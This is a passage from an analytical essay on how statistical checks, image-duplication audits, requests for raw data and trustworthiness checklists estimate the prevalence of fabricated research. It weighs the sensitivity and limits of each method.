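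Schmidt is probably right that corrections are more common than the search suggested, but they cannot explain most of the inconsistencies. Corrections make p-values larger, and when the Dutch psychologist Daniël Lakens reanalysed the data, he found that only about a third of the inconsistent p-values were larger than the recalculated ones, as Schmidt reports. Many of the rest came from copying errors, or from authors who wrote "<" instead of "=" or reported a very small p-value as exactly .000.

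By Schmidt's recalculation of a later validation study by statcheck's developers, the program correctly flagged 29 of 1,120 results, wrongly flagged 19 and missed an estimated 27. Its flags were right only 60 percent of the time and it found about half of the inconsistent results, which makes it a poor basis for commenting publicly on anyone's paper. But the misses and false alarms largely cancelled out, so statcheck flagged 4.3 percent of results when about 5 percent were inconsistent. The program can therefore give a reasonable estimate of how common such errors are, even though it is unreliable about particular papers.

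The estimate still covers only results in a standard format. In the comparison with the manual check, statcheck found 67.5 percent of the results, and it usually missed those in tables. Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, tested it on 187 short phrases and showed that a semicolon or square brackets in the wrong place can make it skip a result. It also misclassified tests it does not support as chi-square tests. Böschen, who has written a competing program, concludes that nobody should use statcheck to look for irregularities. That seems too harsh for journals that enforce the standard format, but these flaws are a good reason not to compare error rates between fields that format results differently.

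### Patient groups that are too alike or too different

GRIM and statcheck look for numbers that contradict each other. The method John Carlisle used on Fujii's trials looks for numbers that are possible but unlikely. In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients receive the treatment, so the groups should differ a little in age, weight and other characteristics measured beforehand. Carlisle's test asks whether they differ by about as much as chance predicts. The version that Klang and Olsson (2026) used in *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample* has four steps:

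1. For each characteristic, take the average, the standard deviation and the number of patients in every group from the published table.
2. Calculate the probability that random allocation would produce a difference at least as large as the one reported. Klang and Olsson did this in two or three ways and kept the answer closest to 0.5, which is the least suspicious.
3. Subtract that probability from 1, so that a number near 0 means the groups are almost identical and a number near 1 means they are far apart.
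4. Combine the numbers for all the characteristics into one. The usual method converts each number into a position on the bell curve, adds the positions, divides by the square root of how many there are, and converts the result back.

If a trial was properly randomised and the assumptions hold, the final number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so about 5 percent of such trials should score below 0.05 and another 5 percent above 0.95.

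The method gets its power from combining the characteristics. If four of them each score 0.1, which is unremarkable, each score corresponds to −1.28 on the bell curve. These add up to −5.13, and dividing by 2, the square root of four, gives −2.56. That converts back to a score of 0.005, so groups this similar should occur in only one trial in 200.

But the calculation treats the four characteristics as independent. If they are weight, waist, hip and body fat, a trial whose groups happen to match on one will probably match on all of them. The four scores together are then little more evidence than one, and the true odds are closer to one in ten.

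Klang and Olsson applied the test to 568 trials that entered PubMed in the first 18 days of February 2022, whatever their subject or journal. Of these, 149 (26.2 percent) scored below 0.05 or above 0.95, compared with the 10 percent expected by chance.

Some papers probably labelled standard errors as standard deviations, or the reverse. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the group's size, so with 100 patients in a group it is ten times smaller. A reader who takes it for the standard deviation will think that the patients barely varied and that an ordinary difference between the groups is enormous. The opposite mistake makes groups look too similar. Klang and Olsson found that such mix-ups could account for 32 of the 149 extreme trials, which would leave 117, or 20.6 percent of all the trials.

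They also recalculated the results assuming that all the characteristics within a trial were correlated, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (perfectly correlated). The table shows the share of trials with extreme scores, without the adjustment for mislabelled figures.

| Assumed correlation | Groups too similar | Groups too different | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.9% | 18.3% | 26.2% |
| 0.2 | 6.0% | 16.9% | 22.9% |
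| 0.4 | 3.3% | 13.7% | 17.1% |
| 0.6 | 2.1% | 10.4% | 12.5% |
| 0.8 | 1.1% | 8.1% | 9.2% |
| *Expected by chance* | *5%* | *5%* | *10%* |

At a correlation of 0.8, the total is slightly below what chance would produce. Klang and Olsson consider it unlikely that the characteristics in every trial are all so closely correlated, and they are surely right. But nobody knows the correct correlation, which must vary from trial to trial. Their conclusion that at least twice as many trials as expected are extreme holds only if the correlations are weak.

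Fujii's groups were too similar, a pattern only slightly more common than expected. Klang and Olsson found 45 such trials where they expected 28, and the excess disappears at a correlation of 0.4. Most of the extreme trials had groups that were too different. Someone inventing a trial would have little reason to make the groups differ, since unbalanced groups make a trial less convincing. A real trial could look unbalanced if doctors steered healthier patients towards the new treatment, or if someone made a mistake in the table.

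Chance alone cannot explain the most extreme results, though. Klang and Olsson found 53 trials with scores of 0.999 or more, where they expected fewer than one. Even at a correlation of 0.8, there were about 14. At least some of these trials were flawed, misreported or unsuited to the test. Klang and Olsson did not investigate individual trials, so they cannot tell which.

Small technical choices also affect the total. Carlisle earlier found extreme scores in 15.6 percent of 5,087 mostly anaesthetic trials. He excluded probabilities that the software rounded to exactly 0 or 1, whereas Klang and Olsson included them. When Klang and Olsson used a different formula to combine the characteristics, the share of trials with groups that were too different fell from 18.3 to 14.1 percent. The gap between 15.6 and 26.2 percent is therefore poor evidence that fraud is rarer in anaesthesia or has increased.

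The test also does not examine a trial's results, so a doctor who recruits and randomises real patients but invents their responses to the drug will pass it.

### First digits

Financial auditors have long looked for fraud with Benford's law, which describes how often each digit comes first in many natural collections of numbers. The probability that a number starts with the digit *d* is

P(*d*) = log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*)

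This gives 30.1 percent for 1, 17.6 percent for 2 and only 4.6 percent for 9. The reason is easiest to see in something that grows by a steady percentage, such as a town's population. A town of 1,000 people has to double before its population starts with a 2, but a town of 9,000 needs to grow by only a ninth to reach 10,000. A population growing this way therefore spends much longer starting with 1 than with 9.

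Benford's law works best for numbers that range from very small to very large, with many more small ones. River lengths fit this pattern, but human heights do not, since almost every adult height in centimetres starts with 1. Eckhartt and Ruxton (2023), in *Investigating and preventing scientific misconduct using Benford's Law*, recommend using at least 200 numbers. Crone and Green conclude that data in psychology rarely meet the conditions.

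The best-known evidence for testing results against Benford's law comes from the sociologist Andreas Diekmann, who asked people to invent regression coefficients, which express how strongly one thing predicts another. Published coefficients follow the law. The invented ones had fairly convincing first digits but unconvincing later ones, so Diekmann advised checking the second digit onwards. Crone and Green list studies in medicine, economics, accounting and biology that used the law to tell retracted work from sound work.

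Eckhartt and Ruxton's own study is the only one in biology. They searched for retracted papers at a publisher that requires authors to share their data, and only two of the 23 entries they found were usable. Both concerned animal personality, such as how long a fish takes to leave its shelter. They compared the data from these two papers with three similar data sets that nobody had questioned.

Their results are weaker than they look. The test they recommend compares the average digit with the average expected under Benford's law, and in their table both retracted data sets fail it by a wide margin. But the table's values for first digits are about six times too large. By their own formulas, each should equal the square of another number in the same row, and none does. With the correct values, one retracted data set passes at the usual 5 percent threshold and the other narrowly fails.

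A broader test, which compares how often each digit appears, still separates the two groups. The retracted data sets scored 251 and 297 on first digits, and the others scored between 8 and 19. Part of that gap is due to size, because larger data sets score higher for the same deviation. The retracted data sets contained more than 1,000 numbers each, and the others contained at most 316. Dividing the scores by size narrows the gap but does not close it. This is some evidence that Benford's law can help with suitable data, but it comes from two papers that other people had already caught.

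### Researchers who faked data on request

The inventors of most of these checks developed or tested them on exposed frauds, so nobody knows how well they work on frauds that went unnoticed. *Contributions towards understanding and building sustainable science* (Hartgerink, 2020) reports two experiments that avoid this problem. Hartgerink and three colleagues paid researchers to fake the results of well-known psychology studies, then compared the fakes with genuine results from large projects in which many laboratories had run the same studies.

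The first experiment used anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. Thirty-nine psychologists invented averages and standard deviations for four studies, in which people estimated quantities such as the height of Mount Everest. They could earn $30, and the three whose fakes were hardest to detect won another $50. The experiment compared these invented results with 36 genuine sets.

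In the second experiment, 28 researchers invented figures for individual participants in a Stroop test. People in this test name the colour a word is printed in, which takes longer when the word names a different colour. The team compared these fakes with 21 genuine data sets.

The table shows how well each check distinguished fake results from genuine ones. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen fake looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine result, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

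| Check | Invented averages | Invented individual data |
|---|---|---|
| Too many high p-values | 0.50–0.52 | – |
| First digits (Benford's law) | – | 0.02–0.55 |
| Last digits | – | 0.38–0.51 |
| Correlations between measures | – | 0.55–0.83 |
| Similarity of standard deviations (best version) | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Size of the effect | 0.73–0.76 | 0.98 |

The digit tests failed to distinguish fake data from genuine data. When applied to average response times, the Benford's law test scored far below 0.5 because the fakes followed the law more closely than the genuine data did. Response times fit the law poorly because hardly anyone answers in under 50 milliseconds or takes longer than two seconds. At a strict threshold, the test flagged all 28 fakes and all 21 genuine data sets.

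The check for too many high p-values is closely related to Carlisle's. It tests whether groups are too similar, a pattern that exposed Fujii. The psychologists in the first experiment did not make their groups too similar, so a pattern that exposed one prolific cheat may be rare among others.

Checking the similarity of standard deviations, the clue that led Simonsohn to Sanna, did better, but only after the team adjusted the test. They had planned to pool all the standard deviations from the four studies, which made no sense for quantities as different as miles and numbers of births. One version of the planned test flagged all 75 sets of results, genuine and fake. When the team compared only the standard deviations of similar quantities, the best version caught 9 of the 39 fakes and flagged none of the 36 genuine results.

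The test detected 23 percent of the fraudulent results and raised no false alarms, but 36 genuine results are too few to show that it would be useful for screening. The true false alarm rate could be as high as 8 percent. If one paper in a hundred is fraudulent, the test would flag 23 of the 100 frauds among 10,000 papers, along with anywhere from zero to about 800 sound papers. The team also chose this version of the test after the planned one had failed, which tends to make a test look better than it is.

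In the second experiment, the same check separated fake from genuine data perfectly, but only when the two were compared with each other. The usual threshold would have flagged every genuine data set too. An investigator therefore needs trustworthy data from the same kind of study for comparison, and no such data exist for most published findings.

The size of the effect was the simplest clue. The researchers made their invented Stroop effects too large, and only 3 of the 28 fell within the range of the genuine ones. This clue would be less reliable in the published literature. Hartgerink points out that honest published effects also tend to be too large, because journals prefer striking results.

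Someone who fakes data for a gift card may take less care than someone whose career depends on it, or more care if told to expect a statistical check, and the experiments cannot show which. Their sensitivity figures apply to volunteers faking two well-known effects. Hartgerink advises against using statistics alone to detect fabrication.

### The same checks on retracted papers

In a thesis, Crone tested several of the checks by comparing 70 psychology papers that journals had retracted for fabricated or falsified data with 366 similar papers, mostly from the same journals and years. Some papers lacked the numbers needed for some checks.

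| Check | Retracted papers | Comparison papers |
|---|---|---|
| Averages that failed GRIM | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Average and standard deviation pairs that failed GRIMMER | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| Papers with an inconsistent p-value (statcheck) | 55.8% | 66.2% |
| Papers with a serious inconsistency (statcheck) | 17.6% | 25.1% |
| Papers with a suspicious set of p-values | 0% | 3.1% |
| Median effect size (in standard deviations) | 0.95 | 0.57 |

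Only effect size clearly distinguished the retracted papers. Crone compared 36 retracted papers individually with their closest matches, and 19 had significantly larger effects.

The GRIM result is less surprising than it seems. Crone suggests that Stapel's many retractions help to explain why social psychology dominates the sample. Stapel invented whole data files, and averages calculated from a data file are mathematically possible even when the data are fake. Crone also had to guess the size of many groups by dividing the total number of participants evenly, which makes both GRIM and GRIMMER less accurate. A sample of people who altered their averages by hand might give a different result.

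Statcheck found fewer errors in the retracted papers than in the others. Crone suggests that people who fake data may report their results more carefully to avoid suspicion. The difference may be due to chance, because the software could find results in only 34 of the retracted papers. Still, the finding does not support treating reporting errors as a sign of fraud.

Large effects may be a weaker sign of fraud than they appear in this sample. Colleagues grew suspicious of Stapel partly because his results were too good. If large effects help expose fraud, detected frauds will have larger effects than undetected ones, and a check based on effect size will miss more undetected frauds than we would expect from Crone's figures.

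### Why the share of flagged papers is not a fraud rate

The earlier formula for estimating prevalence from a flag rate divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is the rate at which a check flags fraudulent papers minus the rate at which it flags sound ones. If that difference is close to zero, the share of flagged papers contains almost no information about how common fraud is.

Crone's figures for GRIM come close to this. If they held generally, 1.5 percent of averages would be impossible in a literature with no fraud, and 2.0 percent in one that was entirely fraudulent. For statcheck the difference is negative, so more fraud would mean fewer flagged papers. Nuijten and colleagues' finding that half of papers contain an inconsistency is good evidence about how carefully psychologists report results, but it cannot be used to estimate how many of them cheat.

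Unlike a count of established frauds, a count of flags also gives no minimum number of frauds, because nobody has confirmed the flags. All 36 articles that failed GRIM could contain only honest mistakes, and some of the 35 that passed could rest on invented data. Subtracting the flags expected by chance does not isolate fraud either. Klang and Olsson found 92 extreme trials beyond the number expected by chance, but mislabelled figures, related characteristics and failed randomisation could produce an excess without any fabrication.

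To turn flags into a fraud rate, someone would have to examine the original data behind random samples of both flagged and unflagged papers. The unflagged sample is needed to show how many frauds the check misses. Brown and Heathers asked for data only from authors whose papers had failed, and fewer than half supplied anything the two researchers could check. A journal editor can insist on seeing the data before publishing a paper, as Carlisle later did with trials submitted to *Anaesthesia*.

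## What turns up when every paper in a group is checked?

Sleuths usually check a paper because something about it or its author already looks suspicious, so their findings reveal little about the papers nobody has checked. An audit avoids this problem because the auditor picks a group in advance, such as every trial submitted to one journal, and checks all of it.

Leaving aside what the journal does next, a fake's chance of coming to light is the product of two factors:

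detection probability = chance that someone looks × sensitivity of the check

A complete audit ensures that every paper is checked, but it doesn't make the check better at detecting fraud. If a check detects a third of all faked images, it will still miss the other two thirds when it is run on every paper in a field, as well as any fraud that doesn't involve images.

Choosing which researchers to check can greatly distort the measured rate. *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications* (Bik, Casadevall and Fang, 2016) reports duplicated images in 3.8 percent of the biomedical papers Elisabeth Bik scanned. Among 2,425 other papers by the first and last authors on 559 problem papers, the figure was 11.1 percent. Someone who checked only suspects' papers would have put the rate about three times too high.

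### Images that appear twice

Bik and colleagues checked 20,621 papers published in 40 journals between 1995 and 2014. All of them mention Western blots, a common laboratory test that shows proteins as dark bands in parallel lanes. In 782 of the papers, the same photograph, or part of it, represented different experiments. The team sorted these papers by the most serious kind of duplication in each.

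| Kind of duplication | What a reader sees | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The same image twice, with different labels | 230 (29%) |
| With repositioning | Two overlapping images, one of them shifted, rotated or flipped | 356 (46%) |
| With alteration | Bands or cells copied within or between images, or a patch hiding part of an image | 196 (25%) |

An author can produce a simple duplication by putting the wrong file into a figure. Rotating an image or copying a single band takes more effort, so Bik and her coauthors thought misconduct somewhat more likely in those cases, though they could not establish intent in any of them. They judged that at least half of the problem papers showed signs of deliberate manipulation, or about 1.9 percent of all the papers scanned. Counting only papers with altered images gives 1 percent, and adding those with repositioned images gives 2.7 percent. Even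 when every paper is checked, the estimate of probable misconduct varies almost threefold depending on how one judges the authors' intentions.

Bik and colleagues also did not count blots spliced together from separate lanes or cleaned-up backgrounds, and they compared images only within each paper. The rate varied widely between journals. It was 0.3 percent at *The Journal of Cell Biology*, which inspects images before publication, and 12.4 percent at the *International Journal of Oncology*.

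Software now does much of the searching. Imagetwin, a program launched in 2022, checks a paper's images for areas that match each other or match published images in a large database. For a year from March 2023, the American Society for Microbiology ran it on every accepted manuscript with suitable images at its 15 journals. A specialist inspected whatever the program flagged, then laid one image over the other in Photoshop and subtracted the colours, which turns identical areas black. Staff asked the authors to explain the matches that remained and, where necessary, to send the original data.

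Staff at the American Society for Microbiology screened 2,627 manuscripts and found duplications in 248, or 9.4 percent. Chaturvedi, Hibbard and colleagues (2025), in *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy*, give the rate as 3.9 percent, which is the share of all 6,416 accepted manuscripts, including those with no images to check. They conclude that duplication, at least in these journals, has not increased since Bik's scan. But Bik scanned only papers likely to contain suitable images, so 9.4 percent is the fairer figure to compare with Bik's 3.8 percent. The difference doesn't show that duplication has more than doubled, because the two counts used different methods and rules. For instance, the society counted control images that authors had reused without saying so, while Bik did not count controls reused within the same experiment.

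Most of the 248 cases of duplication at the society's journals had innocent explanations. Authors had left placeholder images in their figures, mislabelled folders or reused a control on purpose. The journals withdrew acceptance from only six manuscripts, whose authors could not explain the problem or produce the original data. Six is probably an undercount of misconduct, since an author who had faked a figure might also have had a convincing replacement ready.

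### A field where two in five papers had problems

*High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* (Aquarius, van de Voort and colleagues, 2025) reported a far higher rate. The Dutch team had planned to combine the results of all the relevant animal studies to learn which treatments protect the brain after a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed on the brain's surface. Hundreds of compounds had supposedly worked in animals, yet doctors have no effective treatment for this kind of brain injury. That seemed implausible, and when the team looked more closely they found reused images in several studies. They dropped their original question and checked the images in all 608 articles.

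The team began by inspecting a random sample of 80 articles by eye. They then ran Imagetwin on the whole group several times between February and October 2024, and the company that makes it compared the 608 articles with one another. Two team members reviewed every suspicious article and cleared seven, some after hearing from authors or editors.

That left 243 problematic articles, or 40 percent, and all but four had image problems. In 133 articles, an image overlapped with one in a different article. The overlap was within a single figure in 102 articles and between two figures of the same article in 39. Some articles had more than one kind of overlap.

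Journals had already acted on only 12 of these 243 articles, or about 5 percent, retracting 3 and correcting 9 for reasons unconnected with the audit. For every problematic article already caught, the audit found about 19 more. A count based on retractions alone would have been too low by a factor of 81, and nothing in the retraction record would have indicated that factor.

This was partly because nobody had complained. After Aquarius and colleagues reported the problems, journals retracted another 16 of the articles and corrected another 46 by July 2025. But most of the 243 still carried no notice, and nine of the corrected articles still had image problems.

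The 40 percent is not directly comparable with Bik's 3.8 percent, because Bik did not look for overlaps between papers. Counting only overlaps within an article would leave between 102 and 141 of the 608, or 17 to 23 percent, so the difference in counting rules explains only part of the gap.

A better explanation is that this field was unusual. The team checked it because its results looked too good, and they suspect that its rapid growth attracted people who wanted easy publications. Seventy-five percent of the articles, and 88 percent of the problematic ones, had a corresponding author in China. But 30 of the 155 articles without one (19 percent) were also problematic. That is still several times Bik's rate, so the high total doesn't come from one country alone.

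Aquarius and colleagues did not establish fraud in any article. They argue that problems this widespread, at so many institutions, are unlikely all to be innocent. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show how many are innocent. The kind of overlap provides some evidence. At the microbiology journals, only about 5 percent of duplications involved an image from an earlier publication, whereas more than half of the problematic haemorrhage articles shared an image with another article. Someone who confuses two files while assembling a figure will usually duplicate an image from the same study. Accidentally printing another paper's image as a new result is less likely, although it could happen in a laboratory that publishes several papers from one project.

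The count also depended on the software. During the audit, its makers improved its ability to find matches, and its database grew from 50 million to 75 million images. The software missed some problems that the team found by eye. Comparing images also cannot catch a researcher who photographs two separate areas of the same tissue slice and labels them as two animals, because the photographs do not overlap. For these reasons, Aquarius and colleagues consider 40 percent a conservative estimate. The true share of papers with image problems is probably higher, but the share that are fraudulent could still be lower than 40 percent.

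They also list earlier audits of other groups. The table puts these beside the three audits already described.

| Papers checked | Share with image problems |
|---|---|
| Papers mentioning Western blots, 40 journals (Bik and colleagues) | 3.8% |
| *Molecular and Cellular Biology* | 6.1% |
| Accepted manuscripts with suitable images, 15 microbiology journals (Chaturvedi and colleagues) | 9.4% (duplications only) |
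| *Toxicology Reports* | 16% |
| Animal studies of depression | 19% |
| *Bioengineered* | more than 25% |
| Animal studies of brain haemorrhage (Aquarius and colleagues) | 39% (40% with other problems) |

The depression figure comes from another team that found the problem while reviewing a field. Berrío and Kalliokoski, in *Fraudulent studies are undermining the reliability of systematic reviews*, call the studies they found "potentially fraudulent" because the images suggest either gross error or manipulation. The publisher of *Bioengineered*, Taylor & Francis, stopped taking new submissions to the journal in 2025 while it investigated a large number of older articles. According to the *Publisher note* (2025), a paper mill may have targeted the journal, whose editorial integrity was compromised in 2021 and 2022. The two highest rates in the table thus come from groups of papers that someone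 already had reason to distrust. None of the groups is a random sample of biology or of science as a whole.

### Fakes that have no twin

All these audits rely on the cheat having copied something. Someone who generates a new image with AI leaves no second copy to find.

Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, tested whether experts could spot images altered with AI. They took 52 genuine images from published studies, some of Western blots and some of tumours grown in laboratory animals. They told ChatGPT Images 2.0 in plain language to reverse the result in each image while keeping the background, which usually took five to ten attempts. Then 24 researchers with PhDs, all active peer reviewers, tried to tell the fakes from the originals.

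The reviewers were right 50.5 percent of the time. On average, they flagged 38.5 percent of the fakes and 38.5 percent of the genuine images, so a flagged image was no more likely to be fake than an unflagged one. The earlier formula for estimating prevalence from flags can't be used here because it would require dividing by zero.

Commercial detectors did somewhat better. The best had a 79 percent chance of rating a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine image, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers*, Gosselin (2025) had earlier tested three free detectors on blots made with ChatGPT 4. The most sensitive caught 96 percent of the fakes but also flagged 46 percent of the genuine blots. If one image in a hundred were fake, only about 2 percent of the images it flagged would be fake. A study of microscope images of tissue reached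 the conclusion in its title, *Experts fail to reliably detect AI-generated histological data*.

The test by Luo and colleagues was difficult for the reviewers in some ways, because they had no training in spotting forgeries and the team discarded failed attempts before showing them anything. The team also did not try software like Imagetwin, which might have matched an altered blot to the published original through its unchanged background. Such software would not help against an image made from scratch or from an unpublished photograph.

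Researchers who would once have faked a result by copying a blot can now order a new one instead. If many do, future image audits will find less duplication even if fraud is just as common, and the drop could be mistaken for growing honesty. All three studies covered only a small number of image types, so how far this has already happened is unknown.

### Looking at the patients' data

For clinical trials, an editor can ask for the spreadsheet of each patient's measurements. John Carlisle, whose test of patient groups helped expose Fujii, did this as an editor at the journal *Anaesthesia*. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle 2020) covers 526 trials submitted between February 2017 and March 2020. Carlisle found false data in 73 (14 percent). He called 43 (8 percent) "zombies", meaning that he thought a journal would have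 retracted the trial if the flaws had been discovered after publication.

Carlisle coloured the cells of each spreadsheet by value so that repeated numbers stood out, sorted the columns in different ways, and searched for repeated sequences. He looked at the digits after the decimal point separately and recalculated the published averages. He could detect far more this way than from a manuscript alone. Among the 153 trials with spreadsheets, he found false data in 44 percent and classed 26 percent as zombies. Among the 373 others, the figures were 2 percent and 1 percent.

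That contrast would be misleading if Carlisle had asked only suspicious authors for their data, as he did for two years. Until March 2019, he requested spreadsheets when something already looked wrong, such as implausible results or an author with a history of false data, and he obtained them for 16 of 314 trials. The journal then began routinely requesting data from the countries that sent it the most manuscripts, which it listed as China, Egypt, India, Iran, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. It also asked authors elsewhere once it had provisionally accepted their trial (Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall, 2024, *Risk of bias and problematic trials*). Under this policy, Carlisle obtained spreadsheets for 137 of 212 trials.

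Most of the spreadsheets, 137 of the 153, therefore came from routine requests. Of these, about 44 percent had false data and 26 percent belonged to zombie trials. The percentages were the same for all 153, so requests based on suspicion had hardly affected the overall percentages.

The choice of countries could still have affected them. But the seven countries also sent trials before the policy changed, so the same countries can be compared before and after. The table adds up Carlisle's counts for each country, and the sums differ from his totals by a trial or two.

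| Trials | When the journal asked for data | Number | False data | Zombies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All countries | On suspicion | 314 | 4% | 3% |
| All countries | Routinely | 212 | 29% | 17% |
| Seven countries | On suspicion | 184 | 7% | 4% |
| Seven countries | Routinely | 126 | 40% | 27% |

In the seven countries, the rates rose about sixfold when the policy changed in the spring of 2019. Before then, Carlisle had probably been missing about five in six of the flawed trials that he could recognise with a spreadsheet, even though he was already examining every submission and was better at this than almost anyone. This is more plausible than a sixfold rise in dishonesty among researchers that spring. His test of patient groups would not have made up the difference, because the groups in 84 percent of the trials with false data were not unusual enough to meet his threshold.

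Checking spreadsheets can miss false data too. Carlisle sometimes found it only on a second or third reading. He had spent hours editing one trial before he noticed, at its fourth revision, that sequences of numbers repeated in one group. The authors explained that an uncredited medical student had made up the data. In another trial, with 536 rows of data, he found that whole segments had been copied when he sorted the rows by age, height and weight, but the journal had already published it. He discovered that three more trials by one set of authors shared some patients, with details such as age changed, only when he opened all three files together while writing his paper.

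"False data" is also a broader category than fraud. Carlisle included impossible values and wrong calculations, whatever their cause, and he called a trial a zombie if he thought its authors had been lying or incompetent. The difference between the two categories was large among trials from outside the seven countries. He had routine-period spreadsheets for 29 of these, and by his counts 12 contained false data, about the same share as elsewhere, but only one was a zombie. The journal had already provisionally accepted many of the 29, so they were probably better than average. Even so, spreadsheet errors seem to be common in trials that are basically sound.

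Bramley and colleagues re-examined the later group of trials for warning signs that could be spotted without the data. They counted 35 problematic trials out of 209, and the journal had spreadsheets for all 35. Each of these trials took place at a single hospital or centre, and they tended to have slightly fewer authors. But many sound trials also fit that description, and no feature of the manuscripts reliably distinguished the problematic trials from the sound ones. Anyone auditing published trials without the data will therefore probably miss most of the worst ones.

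The rate of fakes among submitted manuscripts differs from the rate among published papers, because editors reject some of the fakes. Rejected fakes often end up in other journals, though. By the time Carlisle wrote, about a third of the trials with false data had been published, including 15 zombies. *Anaesthesia* had published three of the trials, two of them after working with the authors to correct what seemed to be honest mistakes.

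### Authors who cannot or will not show their data

Tsuyoshi Miyakawa, the editor of the journal *Molecular Brain*, asked for raw data only when a manuscript's results looked "too beautiful to be true", for instance because the effects were huge or the measurements varied too little. He requested it for 41 of the 180 manuscripts he handled (Miyakawa, 2020, *No raw data, no science*). Researchers withdrew 21 of the 41 without supplying any data. He rejected another 19 because he considered the data inadequate, and in seven of those the data did not match the results. The journal published only one of the 41.

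Fourteen of the other 40 later appeared elsewhere, 12 of them in journals that require or recommend that authors share data with readers. Miyakawa asked the 12 research teams for their data. Ten did not reply, one declined, and one sent data for a single sample per condition when there should have been six.

Miyakawa believes that some of the data never existed, but he also gives more innocent reasons for withdrawing a manuscript. Collecting every original image is tedious, a less demanding journal is easy to find, and he had asked for changes to the statistics at the same time. To guess how many authors had faked their results, he polled researchers on Twitter, then speculated that more than a quarter of the manuscripts he handled might involve fabrication. That estimate rests on his followers' opinions. He did establish that 40 of 180 manuscripts, or 22 percent, looked suspicious to an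 experienced editor and lacked adequate support when he asked for it. The other 139 received only the usual review.

Authors respond very differently when a journal asks all of them for data. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) describes nine months in which *Anaesthesia* requested patient-level data for trials it had sent to reviewers. Of 68 sets of authors, 59 supplied it. Six found errors in their own manuscript after the request, before anyone had pointed to a problem, and one withdrew. So 13 percent provided no data, compared with just over half at *Molecular Brain*.

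The gap probably exists mainly because Miyakawa had picked the manuscripts he trusted least, although the two journals also cover different kinds of research. Bramley did not check whether the 59 data sets were genuine. By 2023, *Anaesthesia* had also been demanding data for four years and had published Carlisle's results, so people with invented trials had good reason to send them elsewhere.

### Trials that fail a checklist

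Reviewers who summarise old trials can rarely get the data, so some use a checklist to decide whether a trial is trustworthy enough to include. *Trustworthiness assessment as an inclusion criterion for systematic reviews* (Weeks, Cuthbert and Alfirevic, 2023) applied one to 374 trials of nutrition during and after pregnancy, all from reviews by Cochrane, an organisation known for careful summaries of medical evidence. The checklist covers, among other things, whether the researchers registered the trial in advance, whether they could have recruited so many patients so quickly, and whether the groups look too similar.

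At first, 128 trials failed, including three that already had a retraction or an expression of concern. Weeks and colleagues tried to contact the researchers behind the other 125, and 35 gave satisfactory answers. That left 93 failures, or 25 percent. Journals had warned readers about only 3 of those 93, or about 3 percent, which is close to the 5 percent of haemorrhage studies that they had retracted or corrected.

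The two figures measure different things, however. The image audit found visible defects, whereas many of the pregnancy trials failed because nobody could verify them. Typically, the researchers had not registered the trial beforehand, or had published it less than six months after it ended without explaining how. Some trials existed only as a conference abstract. Weeks and colleagues could not find a working address for 18 of the 125 trials and received no reply about 39. A missing reply does not prove fraud, since the researcher may have retired years ago.

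A similar audit of COVID-19 drug trials produced an even higher failure rate. Weibel, Meybohm and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of a Research Integrity Assessment (RIA) of Randomized Controlled Trials*, examined 206 studies and found only 57 (28 percent) free of concerns. They excluded 59 (29 percent), most often because the researchers had registered the trial late or not at all. They left 79 undecided, mainly over doubts about ethics approval, and found that the other 11 were not randomised trials. The 59 exclusions mainly show how many researchers ignored the registration rules during a pandemic, so the 29 percent is not a fraud rate.

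*INSPECT-SR*, which presents another of these checklists, notes that problematic trials may result from either misconduct or serious honest error.

### Would another auditor have reached the same numbers?

Carlisle says the most important problem with his paper is that it "records my opinion". He had no fixed threshold for calling a trial a zombie, and he was more willing to do so if the authors had sent him one before. He could see the authors' names and countries, and he wonders whether he became too suspicious of trials from China and Egypt, where he found the most false data, and examined those from Japan and South Korea less closely. The later analysis by Bramley and colleagues does not resolve this problem, because it used the results of the original investigations and they also describe the categories as subjective.

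Agreement between assessors is mediocre where researchers have measured it. Mol, Lai and colleagues (2023) asked several people to assess the same trials with a draft of the checklist published in *Checklist to assess Trustworthiness in RAndomised Controlled Trials (TRACT checklist)*. The assessors' yes-or-no answers matched 65 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for coin tosses. In the COVID-19 audit, pairs of assessors scored 0.5 for agreement on a scale from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect). One member of each pair was a beginner, which may have lowered the score. The pairs agreed more on factual matters than on whether a result was plausible.

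This disagreement is a serious problem for an author whose trial is on the list. It distorts the overall rate less, as long as the assessors are too harsh about as often as they are too lenient. A bias they all share would not cancel out, and the best protection against it is for someone else to investigate the flagged papers.

*Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* (Shivantha, Au and colleagues, 2025) covers 891 suspicious papers that the team reported to journals. By April 2024 the journals had decided 263 cases. They retracted 152 of the papers and attached an expression of concern to 75, so they shared the team's doubts in 86 percent of the cases they decided. They corrected 6 papers and found no need to act on the other 30. This is good evidence that such suspicions are often well founded, but 86 percent may overstate how often,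 because 628 cases were still open and journals may have settled the clearest ones first. If every open case turned out to be harmless, the share would fall to 25 percent.

The objection that the audited groups are unrepresentative is harder to answer. Carlisle thinks his findings probably apply to most journals, but he gives no evidence beyond the remark that submissions to *Anaesthesia* are unlikely to be unique. He classed as zombies 26 percent of the trials for which he had spreadsheets, and 17 percent of all those that arrived while the journal was routinely asking for data. Others who used his numbers have sometimes enlarged them. Mol and colleagues wrote that 26 percent of the trials were "entirely fabricated", although Carlisle's zombies include the work of incompetent authors. Ioannidis (2024), in *Transparency, bias, and reproducibility across science*, wrote that 30 to 40 percent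 of the trials whose data Carlisle had demanded were zombies, and estimated that there may be half a million such trials if the rest of medicine is like *Anaesthesia*.

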